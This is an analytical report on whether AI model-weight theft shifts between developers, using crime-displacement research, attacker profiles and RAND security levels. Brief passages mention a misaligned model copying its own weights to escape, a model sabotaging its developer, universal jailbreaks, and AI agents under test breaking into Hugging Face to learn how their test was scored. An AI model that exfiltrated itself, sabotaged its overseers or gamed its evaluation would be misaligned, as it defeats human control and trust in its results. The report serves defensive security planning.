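Guerette and Bowers's 2009 review is the standard source on situational prevention, which means changing the setting of a crime with measures such as locks, gates and better lighting. Of the more than 200 evaluations they started with, 102 allowed some check for displacement or diffusion, and these contained 574 separate checks, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. Two reviewers independently recorded whether the evidence in each check was "consistent with" either effect. They found signs of displacement in 26% of the checks and of diffusion in 27%.

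The first figure is the share of checks that found displacement. It doesn't measure how many crimes moved in each, though people sometimes quote it as if a quarter of prevented crime moved. Guerette and Bowers could measure how much crime moved for only 13 studies. In those, displacement was partial when it occurred, and diffusion was slightly more likely than displacement.

The average also combines kinds of displacement that were found at different rates. Researchers found displacement by place in 23% of the checks for it, by target in 33%, and by time in 36%. But only 14% of all checks were for a change of target, and 5% for a change of time. Researchers may have checked for these mainly where they already suspected them, which would inflate the 33% and 36% figures. Even so, the reassuring results come mostly from checks for displacement by place, the kind that matters least to an AI developer.

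Later reviews deal mainly with policing. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) collected 65 studies of extra police attention to small high-crime places, 27 of them randomized experiments. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of 78 tests, and benefits were more likely to spread to the surrounding streets than crime was to move there. Among the exceptions it mentions is a study by Blattman and others that found modest displacement. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits in large-scale geographic areas* (Telep and colleagues, 2014) found 43 studies of larger areas, 20 of them with usable figures, and concluded that displacement was not common there either.

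Most of these researchers were mainly studying something else when they checked for displacement. Weisburd and colleagues designed *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?* (2006) to look for it. They chose two places in Jersey City, one known for street prostitution and one for drug dealing, where police mounted intensive operations. Observers made more than 6,000 visits of 20 minutes each to these places and to neighbouring areas that got no extra policing. The neighbouring areas mostly improved, so crime had not simply moved there. Two sites are too few to show how often this happens. The researchers also asked offenders why they had stayed put. One reason was that other offenders controlled the alternative places, so moving there was dangerous. In an earlier study, prostitutes whom police had driven out of a London park gave up because the next suitable area was too far away to be worth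 the effort.

These answers fit the two usual explanations for diffusion, which Clarke and Weisburd proposed in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*. Offenders may not know how far the new risk extends, so they avoid more places than they need to. Or they may conclude that crime in the area is no longer worth the effort.

Evidence about police patrols applies less directly to a company's own security, because police can arrest people. An arrest stops a burglar from robbing anyone in town, but better locks at one company leave him free to rob others. The Italian guards are a better comparison, and over half of the robberies they prevented moved to other banks.

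### The same device, hidden and advertised

Economists have studied LoJack, a hidden car tracker, in two countries that introduced it in opposite ways, so it provides a real-world comparison with Kunreuther and Heal's two burglar alarms.

LoJack is a small radio transmitter that starts sending a signal when a car's owner reports it stolen. Trackers can follow the signal, even into a warehouse. In the United States, thieves couldn't tell which cars had one. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) found that where LoJack became available, car theft fell sharply in central cities and more modestly in the rest of the state. Other kinds of crime hardly changed, so car thieves don't seem to have switched to other crimes. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* reports that after LoJack arrived, car theft fell by 50% in Boston,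 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach, though LoJack may not have caused all of each drop.

The device had a large effect even though few cars carried it, because professional thieves steal many cars. Suppose 3% of cars have a transmitter. Someone who steals one car has a 3% chance of picking one of them, but a workshop that strips 50 stolen cars a year has a 78% chance (1 − 0.97⁵⁰) of getting at least one, and the signal leads the police to the workshop. Thieves can't avoid this by choosing a different car, since any car might have a transmitter.

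In Mexico, it was publicly known which car models had LoJack. Ford had an exclusive deal to install it in certain new models, eventually nine, in four states that included Mexico City and Guadalajara, and its dealers advertised it. In *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, Gonzalez-Navarro (2013) used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 to study four groups of cars, which were the LoJack models and all other models, both inside and outside the four states. He compared each group with its own past, allowing for local trends, because displaced thefts could have changed the theft rate in any of the other groups and made it unreliable as a control.

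Thefts of cars with LoJack fell by 48%, from about 247 a year to 128. Outside the four states, where the same models had no LoJack, thefts rose by 52%, or about 22 a year, so 18% of the prevented thefts moved there. The risk to these models rose by 156% in states within 320 km, but Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear increase farther away. The thieves seem to have been supplying buyers who needed parts from those particular models and didn't care where the cars were stolen.

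The 18% figure is imprecise. The study's standard errors give a range of about 12 to 32 thefts a year that moved to other states, or 10% to 27% of those prevented. The study also could have missed thefts that moved to other models within the LoJack states. Thieves were already taking 3,873 of those cars a year, so if the remaining 97 prevented thefts had all moved to them, the total would have risen by only 2.5%, well within the margin of error. This probably didn't happen, since the best estimate is that thefts of those cars fell, but 18% is not a firm upper limit on displacement.

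The Mexican programme also provided a small test of hidden protection. After the first year, owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the tracking service, and only 60% did. Nobody could tell from outside which cars still had it. Yet the reduction in theft risk fell only from 51% in the first year to 44% in the second. Thieves may not have known that the service could lapse. If they did know, the 40% of owners who hadn't paid were getting most of the protection free.

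Drivers without LoJack gained from it in the United States, but some of them lost from it in Mexico. The most likely reason for the difference is whether thieves knew which cars had LoJack. But the countries also differ in other ways, including how much people trust the police, and no one ran the two schemes side by side.

### Attackers with a cause

Car thieves want money and can often find an easier way to get it. People with a political aim may be more persistent, and the best-known evidence about them comes from airport security. The United States began screening airline passengers with metal detectors in January 1973. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) modelled quarterly counts of several kinds of terrorist attack between 1968 and 1988 together, to test whether a fall in one kind came with a rise in another. Hijackings dropped after the detectors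 were introduced, but kidnappings and other hostage-takings increased. When the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on them fell, but assassinations of officials outside the embassies increased.

The embassy case looks like displacement to a more harmful kind of attack, since assassinations are meant to kill and attacks on buildings may not be. Neither result comes from an experiment, though. Many hijackers had been heading for Cuba, and in February 1973, weeks after the metal detectors were introduced, the United States and Cuba agreed to punish or return hijackers. That agreement may have caused some of the fall in hijackings.

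Terrorists changed their methods, targets and types of offence more than they changed countries. Even if every airport had installed metal detectors, the kidnappings could have continued. This suggests that if an AI developer closes one route to a state attacker, the attacker will partly shift to other routes into the same company. Testing only the closed route would therefore overstate how much security the company has gained.

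### Two cases online

Attacks might move more easily online, where distance hardly matters. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) tested this using five years of measurements of denial-of-service attacks, which knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. It looked for changes after police action against "booters", websites that sell these attacks for a few tens of dollars a month. Closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly, presumably because its customers could buy from another. Wider action had a longer effect. When a large hacking forum closed its market for these services, attacks fell for 13 weeks. After the FBI seized several booter sites at once and made arrests in December 2018, attacks were down by a third for at least ten weeks.

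The customers were opportunists with plenty of suppliers to choose from. Even so, when many suppliers disappeared together, the attacks didn't all return immediately, which suggests that having to find a new supplier deters some people, at least for a while.

Card fraud moved more completely. Britain introduced chip cards with PINs in the mid-2000s. Between 2004 and 2007, according to the banks' figures, fraud in British shops fell by more than half, while fraud by internet, phone and mail order almost doubled. Criminals also copied the magnetic strips of British cards and used them in countries whose machines didn't yet read chips. Some of the increase in internet, phone and mail-order fraud would have happened anyway because people were buying far more online. But the chip didn't protect purchases made by typing in a card number, and criminals who already had stolen numbers needed little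 new skill to use them that way.

### What carries over to AI developers

No published study measures whether thieves of model weights move from one AI developer to another, and it is hard to see how anyone could do one at present. The Mexican study used data on hundreds of thefts a year, and the Italian one covered tens of thousands of bank branches. But only a handful of companies hold the most capable models, and a successful theft may never become public. Any estimate of displacement between developers therefore relies on an analogy with other crimes, and its quality depends on whether the reasons that keep burglars from moving to other targets also apply to whoever wants the weights.

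Most of the reasons burglars give up, such as the next target being unfamiliar, far away or hardly worth the trouble, apply badly to states. A state already knows who the other leading developers are, and what it could steal from them is worth a lot of effort. A state can also wait. Evaluations of crime prevention usually follow an area for a short time, so they can miss slow displacement. Burglars took a while to switch to front doors even though the doors were in plain sight. A developer that goes a year without a known intrusion therefore learns little about an attacker who plans over five years.

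One source of friction does carry over. Burglars have a reason to stay in streets they know, and an attacker who has spent years cultivating an employee at A, or learning how A's systems fit together, has a reason to stay with A because he can't use much of that work at B. This protects B more than A, so a developer that overtakes its peers on security may keep the attackers it already has.

The visibility of a developer's security is harder to judge. Relative security can divert a thief only if he can tell which developer is weaker. Ford's dealers told thieves which cars to avoid, and an Italian robber can see a guard from across the street. Outsiders see much less of an AI developer's defences. They can read its policies and the occasional leaked assessment, such as the one that put both OpenAI and Anthropic near RAND's level 3, but they mostly learn how good a defence is by attacking it.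 A real improvement may therefore divert attackers only after they have tried and failed, and a company that merely advertises good security might divert those who believe it.

This secrecy is less likely to make every developer safer, as hidden LoJacks did for every car, because a car workshop has to steal many cars, while a thief of weights may need only one copy. If one developer in ten had an excellent hidden defence, an attacker who picked a developer at random would still have a 90% chance of avoiding it. Hidden defences should work better inside a single company, because an intruder has to get past many points on the way to the weights. If each of fifty points had an independent 3% chance of exposing him, he would be caught 78% of the time, the same odds as for the workshop. But a car thief who is caught goes to prison, while a government hacker working from home loses his access and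 perhaps some of his tools, and can start again.

Displacement also depends on what substitutes are available. In Mexico, the car thieves could get the same model of car a few hours' drive away, but a thief who wants the best AI model may not settle for one that is far behind. When several AI models are about equally good, the closest match in the crime literature is probably the Italian banks, where a few similar targets were near each other. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni found that robberies moved to unguarded banks but not measurably to guarded ones. If thieves of model weights behave the same way, that is another reason to set a minimum level of security for every developer. For banks, though, Maheshri and Mastrobuoni thought that requiring guards might be worthwhile only in some dense cities, where a robber has many alternatives nearby.

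Even a small amount of displacement may matter more for weights than for cars. Preventing 119 thefts while moving 22 to other states left Mexican drivers as a whole better off. With weights, a single success may do most of the harm. Suppose an attacker tries A first and, if he fails, goes on to B with some probability. His chance of success is 30% at each developer until A improves its security and cuts his chance at A to 10%. If he always goes on to B, the chance that he ends up with someone's weights falls from 51% to 37%. If he goes on only 18% of the time, a rate loosely borrowed from the Mexican figure, it falls from 34% to 15%. A's improvement helps the public in both cases, but it removes about a quarter of the risk in the first and more than half in the second. A regulator deciding how much credit to give A would need to know which case is closer to the truth, and the crime research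 doesn't settle that.

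## Who would insist on one company's model weights

Whether a thief who fails at one developer will try another depends mostly on what he wants the weights for. A gang that wants help writing malware can use any good model, but a government that wants to study the model its enemy's army relies on needs that particular model's weights. For each kind of thief, someone assessing the threat can ask what the weights are worth to him, whether an open-weight model or another developer's weights would do instead, whether he has the computers to run them, and how soon a newer model will make them worthless.

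| Thief | Main use for the weights | Would a substitute do? | Can he run them? | When do they go stale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal gang | Help with crime, or extortion | Usually | A few copies | When an open-weight model catches up |
| Rival developer | Catching up | Often | Yes | Within months |
| Insider | Money, a cause or a new company | No, he can only rob his employer | Seldom by himself | Depends on who gets them |
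| State with a large AI industry | Research, espionage and military work | Any leading developer's weights might | Yes, in large numbers | Within months for research |
| State without one | Hacking and weapons work | Often an open-weight model | A few copies | When an open-weight model catches up |

Running a few copies of a model is fairly easy. A model with a trillion learned numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits in the memory of about eight of the large chips that data centres use for AI. The trillion is only a round figure, because developers don't publish the sizes of their best models. A gang with some money could probably rent enough machines for its own use, but speeding up a country's AI research takes whole data centres, which few states and companies have.

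### Criminals and rival firms

Most criminals have little reason to steal a particular company's model weights. ai.rud.is considers GLM 5.3, which anyone can get for free, as capable as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. If that is right, a gang that stole Mythos 5 would risk prison for a model no better than the free one. If GLM 5.3 is some months behind, the theft would only get the gang the same capability some months sooner.

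The hackers Anthropic caught misusing its models between December 2025 and August 2026 all used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, which are less capable than Fable and Mythos. The public couldn't use Fable until June and still can't use Mythos, which weakens this as evidence that hackers don't need the most capable models, but many evidently got useful work out of the others. Criminals can also take over a customer's account, as Anthropic has seen them do, so that someone else pays for the computing.

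Extortionists are opportunistic attackers. Although a developer would pay a ransom only for its own weights, extortionists don't care which developer pays, so relative security may well divert them to a less secure developer.

A rival developer already has a model, so stolen weights are worth only the difference between that model and the stolen one. If its own model is worth 80 and the target's is worth 100, it gains 20 from the theft, before legal costs. An American company couldn't openly sell a stolen model, and it would often learn more from finding out how its competitor trained the model, which it can do by hiring the competitor's employees. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in Situational Awareness that he had heard from friends that the Chinese company ByteDance emailed basically everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them jobs.

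Some rivals may not need to break in, because developers run their models on other companies' computers, and some of those companies also make AI models. In a dispute over whether Anthropic was guarding against this, one participant in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* doubted that cloud companies have teams assigned to steal from partners with their own executives' approval, at least until AI is far more capable. That seems right for now, because a cloud company caught stealing would lose a large customer and its reputation with all the others. But the argument depends on the weights not yet being valuable enough to justify that risk, so it weakens as models improve.

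### Insiders and states

Employees can steal only from their own employer. Worse security at another developer doesn't divert them, so being more secure than its peers doesn't in itself protect a developer against insiders. But an intelligence service that recruits insiders and would accept any leading model can approach employees at several developers and work with whoever agrees.

The model itself could be an insider too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes weight security among the measures for stopping a misaligned model, because such a model might try to copy itself to computers outside the company's control. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wasn't convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop future models from doing this. A model trying to escape would presumably want its own weights rather than any other model's.

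States differ in what they could do with stolen weights. One with a large AI industry could use them to speed up its own research, and any leading developer's model might do. Security may not much affect its choice between OpenAI and Anthropic, because the reviews that Faisal described put both companies at about the same level, so it would go for the more useful model. A state without such an industry could still use a few copies for hacking or weapons work, and if the best model were too hard to get, it might settle for an open-weight one.

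A state may want one company's model because of who uses it. If an enemy's armed forces or spies rely on that model, having its weights would let the state study it at leisure. The weights of a better model from another company would not help with this.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) similarly distinguished between states that target the company specifically and those that do not. Its standard for protecting weights at the time, called ASL-3, committed Anthropic to resisting state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not those that "specifically target us".

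### Models that outsiders can't use

A thief is more likely to insist on one company's weights if he can't get the same abilities another way. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) describes them as one model with identical weights. Fable is on general sale with safeguards that block risky work in biology and hacking, while vetted customers get Mythos, which has looser safeguards. A thief doesn't need to find where Anthropic keeps Mythos, because every computer that runs Fable holds the same weights. But he may not need the weights at all if he can get into a vetted customer's account.

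A developer that keeps a model entirely to itself, for instance because it is dangerous, removes the substitutes for stealing it, since outsiders can't buy an account, jailbreak the model or collect its answers. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which it described as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. It had no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), so outsiders have none of these options. On a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, as thezvi noted.

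Stolen weights don't stay useful for long to a thief who wants to be at the frontier. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 less than three months after releasing it, so someone who stole Mythos 5 in June to overtake other developers would have needed to steal again by September. But someone who wanted help making a known weapon could keep using the stolen model, and the theft would matter until he could have downloaded something equally helpful.

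### Two scenarios of theft by a state

The best-known argument that China would steal American weights is Aschenbrenner's, from June 2024. He complained that AI developers compared their security with that of random start-ups rather than with that of national defence projects. He was criticising relative security, but his own standard was only that American developers stay ahead of the effort China was actually making. He thought that effort was still modest because China's leaders hadn't grasped how important AI would become. Once they did, he expected them to spend billions of dollars on espionage. One security expert told him that even after a private crash programme in security, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority.

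He didn't think weights were worth much yet, because stealing GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, wouldn't do much for China without the recipe for making it. He was right, because a month later Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which was about as good, for free. He most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself, because a country that had fallen far behind could then run many copies and catch up.

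In the meantime he worried more about research secrets, which he thought could be worth ten times the computing power or more to China. He predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and Chinese developers have remained close competitors, as he predicted they would if the secrets leaked. But they could also have stayed close by training on American models' outputs, reading published papers, or coming up with their own ideas. Stolen ideas leave so little trace that it is hard to say what evidence would have proved his prediction of leaks wrong.

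Aschenbrenner's argument that a thief could use a research model to catch up also depends on the thief having enough computers. He thought China might well build more than the United States. If it did, weights would be the main thing it lacked, and stealing them would be very valuable. If it had only a tenth as many computers as the United States, it could run only about a tenth as many artificial researchers and would probably fall behind again unless it kept stealing.

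*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, adds the question of when to steal the weights. China's spies think they can take them from OpenBrain, the leading American company, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. Chinese leaders can steal the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one that they might no longer be able to reach. They wait and steal Agent-2 in February 2027, a month before OpenBrain has Agent-3.

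Suppose a state can attack only once. The current model is worth 50 to it and an attack has a 30% chance of success, so attacking now is worth 15. The state expects next year's model to be worth 200. If it expects its chance of success to fall to 10% by then, waiting is worth 20, so it waits. If the developer is on course to cut that chance to 5%, waiting is worth only 10, so the state attacks now. A year without attacks may therefore mean that an attacker is waiting for a better model, and a developer that announces a big security improvement for next year gives that attacker a reason to act sooner.

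The scenario also makes OpenBrain an obvious target by placing its competitors three to nine months behind. The leading developers have been closer to each other than that in 2026. A state that only wants to catch up could take either OpenAI's or Anthropic's weights, so it could switch targets. It would have a strong reason to insist on one company's weights if that company pulled well ahead, particularly if the company kept its best model for internal use.

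### Why Anthropic worried more about jailbreaks than theft

In May 2025 Anthropic made nearly the opposite argument about a different danger. It was about to apply its ASL-3 protections for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. It wanted to prevent people with basic technical training from using the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Eight days beforehand, it narrowed the security half of the standard. The old version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one excluded every "sophisticated insider", meaning anyone who had lasting access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access.

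Anthropic called this a minor revision. Critics objected to the timing and pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell how many people the new exclusion covered.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. It was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a single way of prompting that defeats a model's safeguards across many harmful requests, than through theft. Few employees could steal the model, so they added little to the risk. ASL-3 also applied to models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher, but there Anthropic was mainly worried about the model sabotaging the company from inside, which could happen without anyone stealing it.

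Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that experts told the company a model would mostly help people with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons through repeated conversations over a long time. A universal jailbreak could give that kind of help to anyone with an account, whereas an employee who stole the weights for personal use would add one dangerous person, or a few if he shared them.

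Weights can be copied, so one theft can give many people access to a model. If a universal jailbreak gives 1,000 dangerous people free use of a model for 14 days before the developer stops it, it allows 14,000 person-days of use. A thief who shares stolen weights with four accomplices for a year allows only 1,825, but if he puts them on the internet and 1,000 dangerous people use them for a year, he allows 365,000. With these invented numbers, the theft is as bad as the jailbreak if there is slightly more than a 3% chance that he puts the weights on the internet.

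People do let weights out. In early 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. In January 2024 an employee of one of the French developer Mistral's customers leaked a version of one of its models. Neither leak required a sophisticated insider or a foreign government, and both turned a small number of users into a potentially unlimited one. (Neither model was dangerous enough for this to matter much, and Meta soon began to give away its successors on purpose.)

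Anthropic expected to strengthen its defences against a newly discovered jailbreak within days or weeks, but it couldn't do anything about a copy of the weights on someone else's computer. In the same document, it acknowledged that stolen weights would allow the long, unrestricted conversations it was worried about.

Anthropic left states that target it out of its threat model on the grounds that further testing should confirm that the model wouldn't make them much more dangerous. A state with its own weapons laboratories may have little to learn from a model that helps beginners, but it might still steal the model to improve its own AI industry. If the state then lost the weights to a leaker or decided to publish them, beginners who could never have stolen the model themselves would get it.

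The May 2025 reasoning is strongest when a model's main danger is that it could help many amateurs, and the thief doesn't share it. It doesn't cover Aschenbrenner's case, in which one state runs a stolen model many thousands of times. Anthropic accounted for that case in its policy, which called for security against states once a model could dramatically speed up AI development.

### Copying a model without stealing it

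A rival that wants a model's abilities may be content with an imitation, which it can get by distillation if it has its own model to train and enough computing power. Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* describes distillation as a shortcut that is hard to block without making the product less useful, because customers pay for the answers. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counted a distillation attack as successful in its August report if the attack collected roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produced a real improvement in coding, hacking or biology.

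A model trained to imitate another learns only what shows up in the original's answers, and it is usually worse than the original. But the company that makes it doesn't have to break into anyone's data centre, and can sell it under its own name.

In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese developers of copying from four American developers, which is the best public evidence of which models Chinese developers will accept. A company that insisted on Claude would have had no reason to copy Grok. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reported that Anthropic itself named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the laboratories it accused of copying its models.

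China rejects the idea that distillation is a kind of theft. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials had defended it in talks that July as a standard technique. Developers everywhere use it, often on their own models, and it isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competitors. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If Washington is right, distillation has been a good enough substitute that Chinese companies have had little need to steal weights.

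Distillation can also spread dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that imitations are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that their makers may release them as open-weight models. A criminal could then download one, with much the same result as if the original had been stolen.

### Whether closing other routes encourages theft

Anthropic has tried to make its models harder to distil. By default it shows users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, and for Fable 5 it also has a smaller model reword much of the commentary between steps of a task. It tested these measures by training other models on the altered transcripts. These models improved clearly less at coding and hacking than models trained on unaltered transcripts, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described the measures as "not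 yet highly robust".

If defences against imitation work, Anthropic expects the weights to become a more tempting target. This shift in method follows from what a thief has to gain. If a rival values a developer's weights at 100 and can make an imitation worth 70 to it, stealing the weights gains it another 30. If an attempt costs 5 and succeeds 10% of the time, it is worth 0.10 × 30 − 5 = −2, and the rival doesn't try. If the developer's defences then reduce the value of the imitation to 20, a theft would gain the rival another 80, so an attempt is worth 0.10 × 80 − 5 = 3.

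The developer may still be better off, because the rival can now expect 28 (the 20 from the imitation, plus a 10% chance of another 80) instead of 70. The public could be worse off, though. Suppose it would lose 50 from a good imitation, nothing from a poor one and 1,000 from the stolen original. Its expected loss has then risen from 50 to 100. The developer could have prevented this by reducing the chance of theft to below 6.25% at the same time, so that the rival still had nothing to gain from an attempt.

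Few distillers would probably turn to stealing model weights. Opening thousands of accounts and breaking into a well-guarded data centre take different skills, and a company that can defend distillation as normal business would find theft harder to justify. It could also distill another developer's model instead. As long as OpenAI's answers are available and nearly as useful, blocking access to Anthropic's mostly sends distillers to OpenAI. The pressure to steal should be greatest when every leading developer has blocked the other ways to copy its models, or when one of them has a model that the rest can't match.

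A state that already has skilled hackers fits Anthropic's argument better. It can let its companies distil the model for as long as that works, then order its hackers to steal the weights when distillation stops working. No public case shows this, but the evidence on terrorists and burglars gives some reason to expect it. A developer that improves its safeguards should at least have someone check whether its weight security has kept up.

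### The public record

There is no publicly confirmed case of anyone stealing the weights of a leading closed model from its developer. Smaller thefts and intrusions have become public, and they give some evidence of how attackers choose targets.

In early 2023 a hacker stole details about OpenAI's technology from an internal forum where employees discussed their work. He didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The company told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, because it believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The intrusion became public only when The New York Times reported it in July 2024. Nobody has published what he was looking for, so we can't learn much from the case about whether another company's secrets would have satisfied him. But because the intrusion stayed secret for more than a year, we also can't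 conclude much from a short list of known incidents.

In 2024, prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. They said he had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with technology companies in China, one of which he had founded. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding didn't take weights. He wanted to build a business, and knowing how to train models stays useful for longer than any one model. There is also no sign that he compared Google's security with its competitors'. Google probably had the best security of any AI developer, as Aschenbrenner noted in Situational Awareness, and Aschenbrenner thought Ding was caught only because he drew attention to himself by promoting his start-ups.

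The contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, but not to its weights, also started from where they worked. Mythos Preview was then available only to organizations Anthropic had chosen, so an outsider who wanted that particular model had few other ways to get it. It is less clear whether these contractors wanted that particular model, since the key they obtained also gave access to others. thezvi thought the most worrying thing they could have done with Mythos Preview was distillation. If so, two weeks of access could have been useful even to a rival that could not get the weights.

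A competitor with weaker security would not have made Ding or the contractors easier to stop. The same is true of whoever leaked LLaMA and the Mistral model, since both leaks began with people whom the developer or its customer had trusted. The sample is small, and it overrepresents clumsy or boastful insiders because skilled foreign hackers are better at avoiding detection.

The clearest recent example of a targeted attack came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. The evaluation group METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how their test was scored. Many companies must have had weaker security than Hugging Face, but breaking into them wouldn't have revealed how the test was scored.

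## How much weight security each attacker calls for

Having better security than its peers doesn't protect a developer from an attacker who wants that developer's weights in particular. To describe how strong the defences must be in that case, public discussion mostly relies on a scale from RAND's report on securing model weights (RAND, 2024). RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at leading AI developers. They sorted attackers by ability and defences by which attackers they can stop, regardless of how secure other companies are.

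### Five classes of attacker

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical examples | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Months | $1 million | Top criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
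| OC4 | 100 specialists with a state's help | A year | $10 million | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states want most | SL5 |

The budgets are upper limits for a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprinted the definitions unchanged two years later.

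An OC3 operation takes perhaps four person-years of work, an OC4 operation takes 100, and an OC5 operation takes several thousand. Budget is a poorer measure of an attacker's capability than effort. Ten million dollars spread over 100 people for a year is $100,000 each, which would hardly cover their salaries, but these attackers already have tools and infrastructure that their government paid for. RAND warns against judging a defence by the cost of buying the means to break it, because a state that already has the means can reuse them for very little.

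An attacker's class depends on ability rather than headcount, because each definition covers any operation "comparable to" the one described. If a lone operator with AI can now do what took ten professionals in 2024, that operator belongs in OC3, and a developer needs SL3 to stop him. AI may therefore move many attackers up a class without changing the definition of any level.

Criminal gangs, rival developers and employees all fall in OC3. States are harder to classify because the same state can belong to two classes, depending on how much it wants something. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. North Korea reportedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year on hacking, so a full OC5 operation could cost more than its annual hacking budget. A developer therefore needs SL5 rather than SL4 if a powerful state would use one of its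 few OC5 operations to steal the developer's weights.

### From attackers to levels

RAND listed 38 kinds of attack in nine categories:

- running unauthorized code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- nontrivial access to data or networks
- unauthorized physical access
- supply chain attacks
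- human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planting an employee

The experts scored each kind of attack from 1 to 5 for how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with it in a single operation, assuming the victim was an average technology company with only basic security. Any score above 1 counted as feasible. The researchers then assigned the countermeasures for each kind of attack to the lowest level at which some attacker could feasibly use it. Eight of the 38 kinds of attack were feasible only for OC4 or OC5, so a company needs the defences against those eight only if it worries about states and not just criminals.

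A company gets much of SL1 just by using modern commercial software and cloud services. SL2 requires good security practice everywhere, including keeping weights on servers and off laptops, but does not address insider threats. At SL3, the company assumes that the attacker already has some unexpected access. It lets fewer people access the weights and requires them to work through software that resists copying. At SL4, the company does not trust software at the most important points, so it uses hardware to limit how much data can leave. At SL5, it keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except when they are in production use.

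Higher levels also call for more independent layers of defence, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The doubling makes sense if stronger attackers are also better at breaking each layer. For example, if an OC3 attacker breaks a given layer 20% of the time, an OC4 attacker 45% and an OC5 attacker 67%, each has about a 4% chance of getting through all the layers at the level meant to stop them. These figures are invented, and the calculation again assumes that the layers fail independently.

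The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3, but they disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everybody, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND offered the levels as rough benchmarks and said they were not a compliance regime. A company can also enforce every measure on a list perfectly and still lack an important one that the list omits.

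### How a leader can fall short

To find the security level a developer needs, an evaluator identifies the most capable attacker the developer must stop, looks up the matching level, and checks whether the developer meets it in all nine categories. Rankings mislead at this last step because, as RAND found, extra investment in one category doesn't make up for gaps in another. A developer's real level is therefore close to that of its weakest category.

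Suppose developer A is at SL4 in eight categories and SL2 in human intelligence, while developer B is at SL3 in all nine. A would rank first by average, with about 3.8 to B's 3. But a criminal group that bribes one of A's employees may get the weights, and the same group would probably fail at B. Neither developer would stop a standard operation by a leading intelligence agency. A could truthfully tell its board that it leads the industry while still being below the level needed against ordinary criminal groups.

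A single badly protected copy of the weights has the same effect, however well the company guards the others.

Meeting a security level doesn't make a developer safe from every attacker in the matching class. SL4 means only that a system can "likely thwart most" standard state operations, and a state can try more than once.

### What SL5 would involve

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) began to specify the level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group with about 100 people on its technical side, including security engineers from leading AI developers. The draft credits senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI as contributors but notes that they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

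This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as putting up a shielded building or getting a chip maker to redesign a chip. The task force wants leading developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to.

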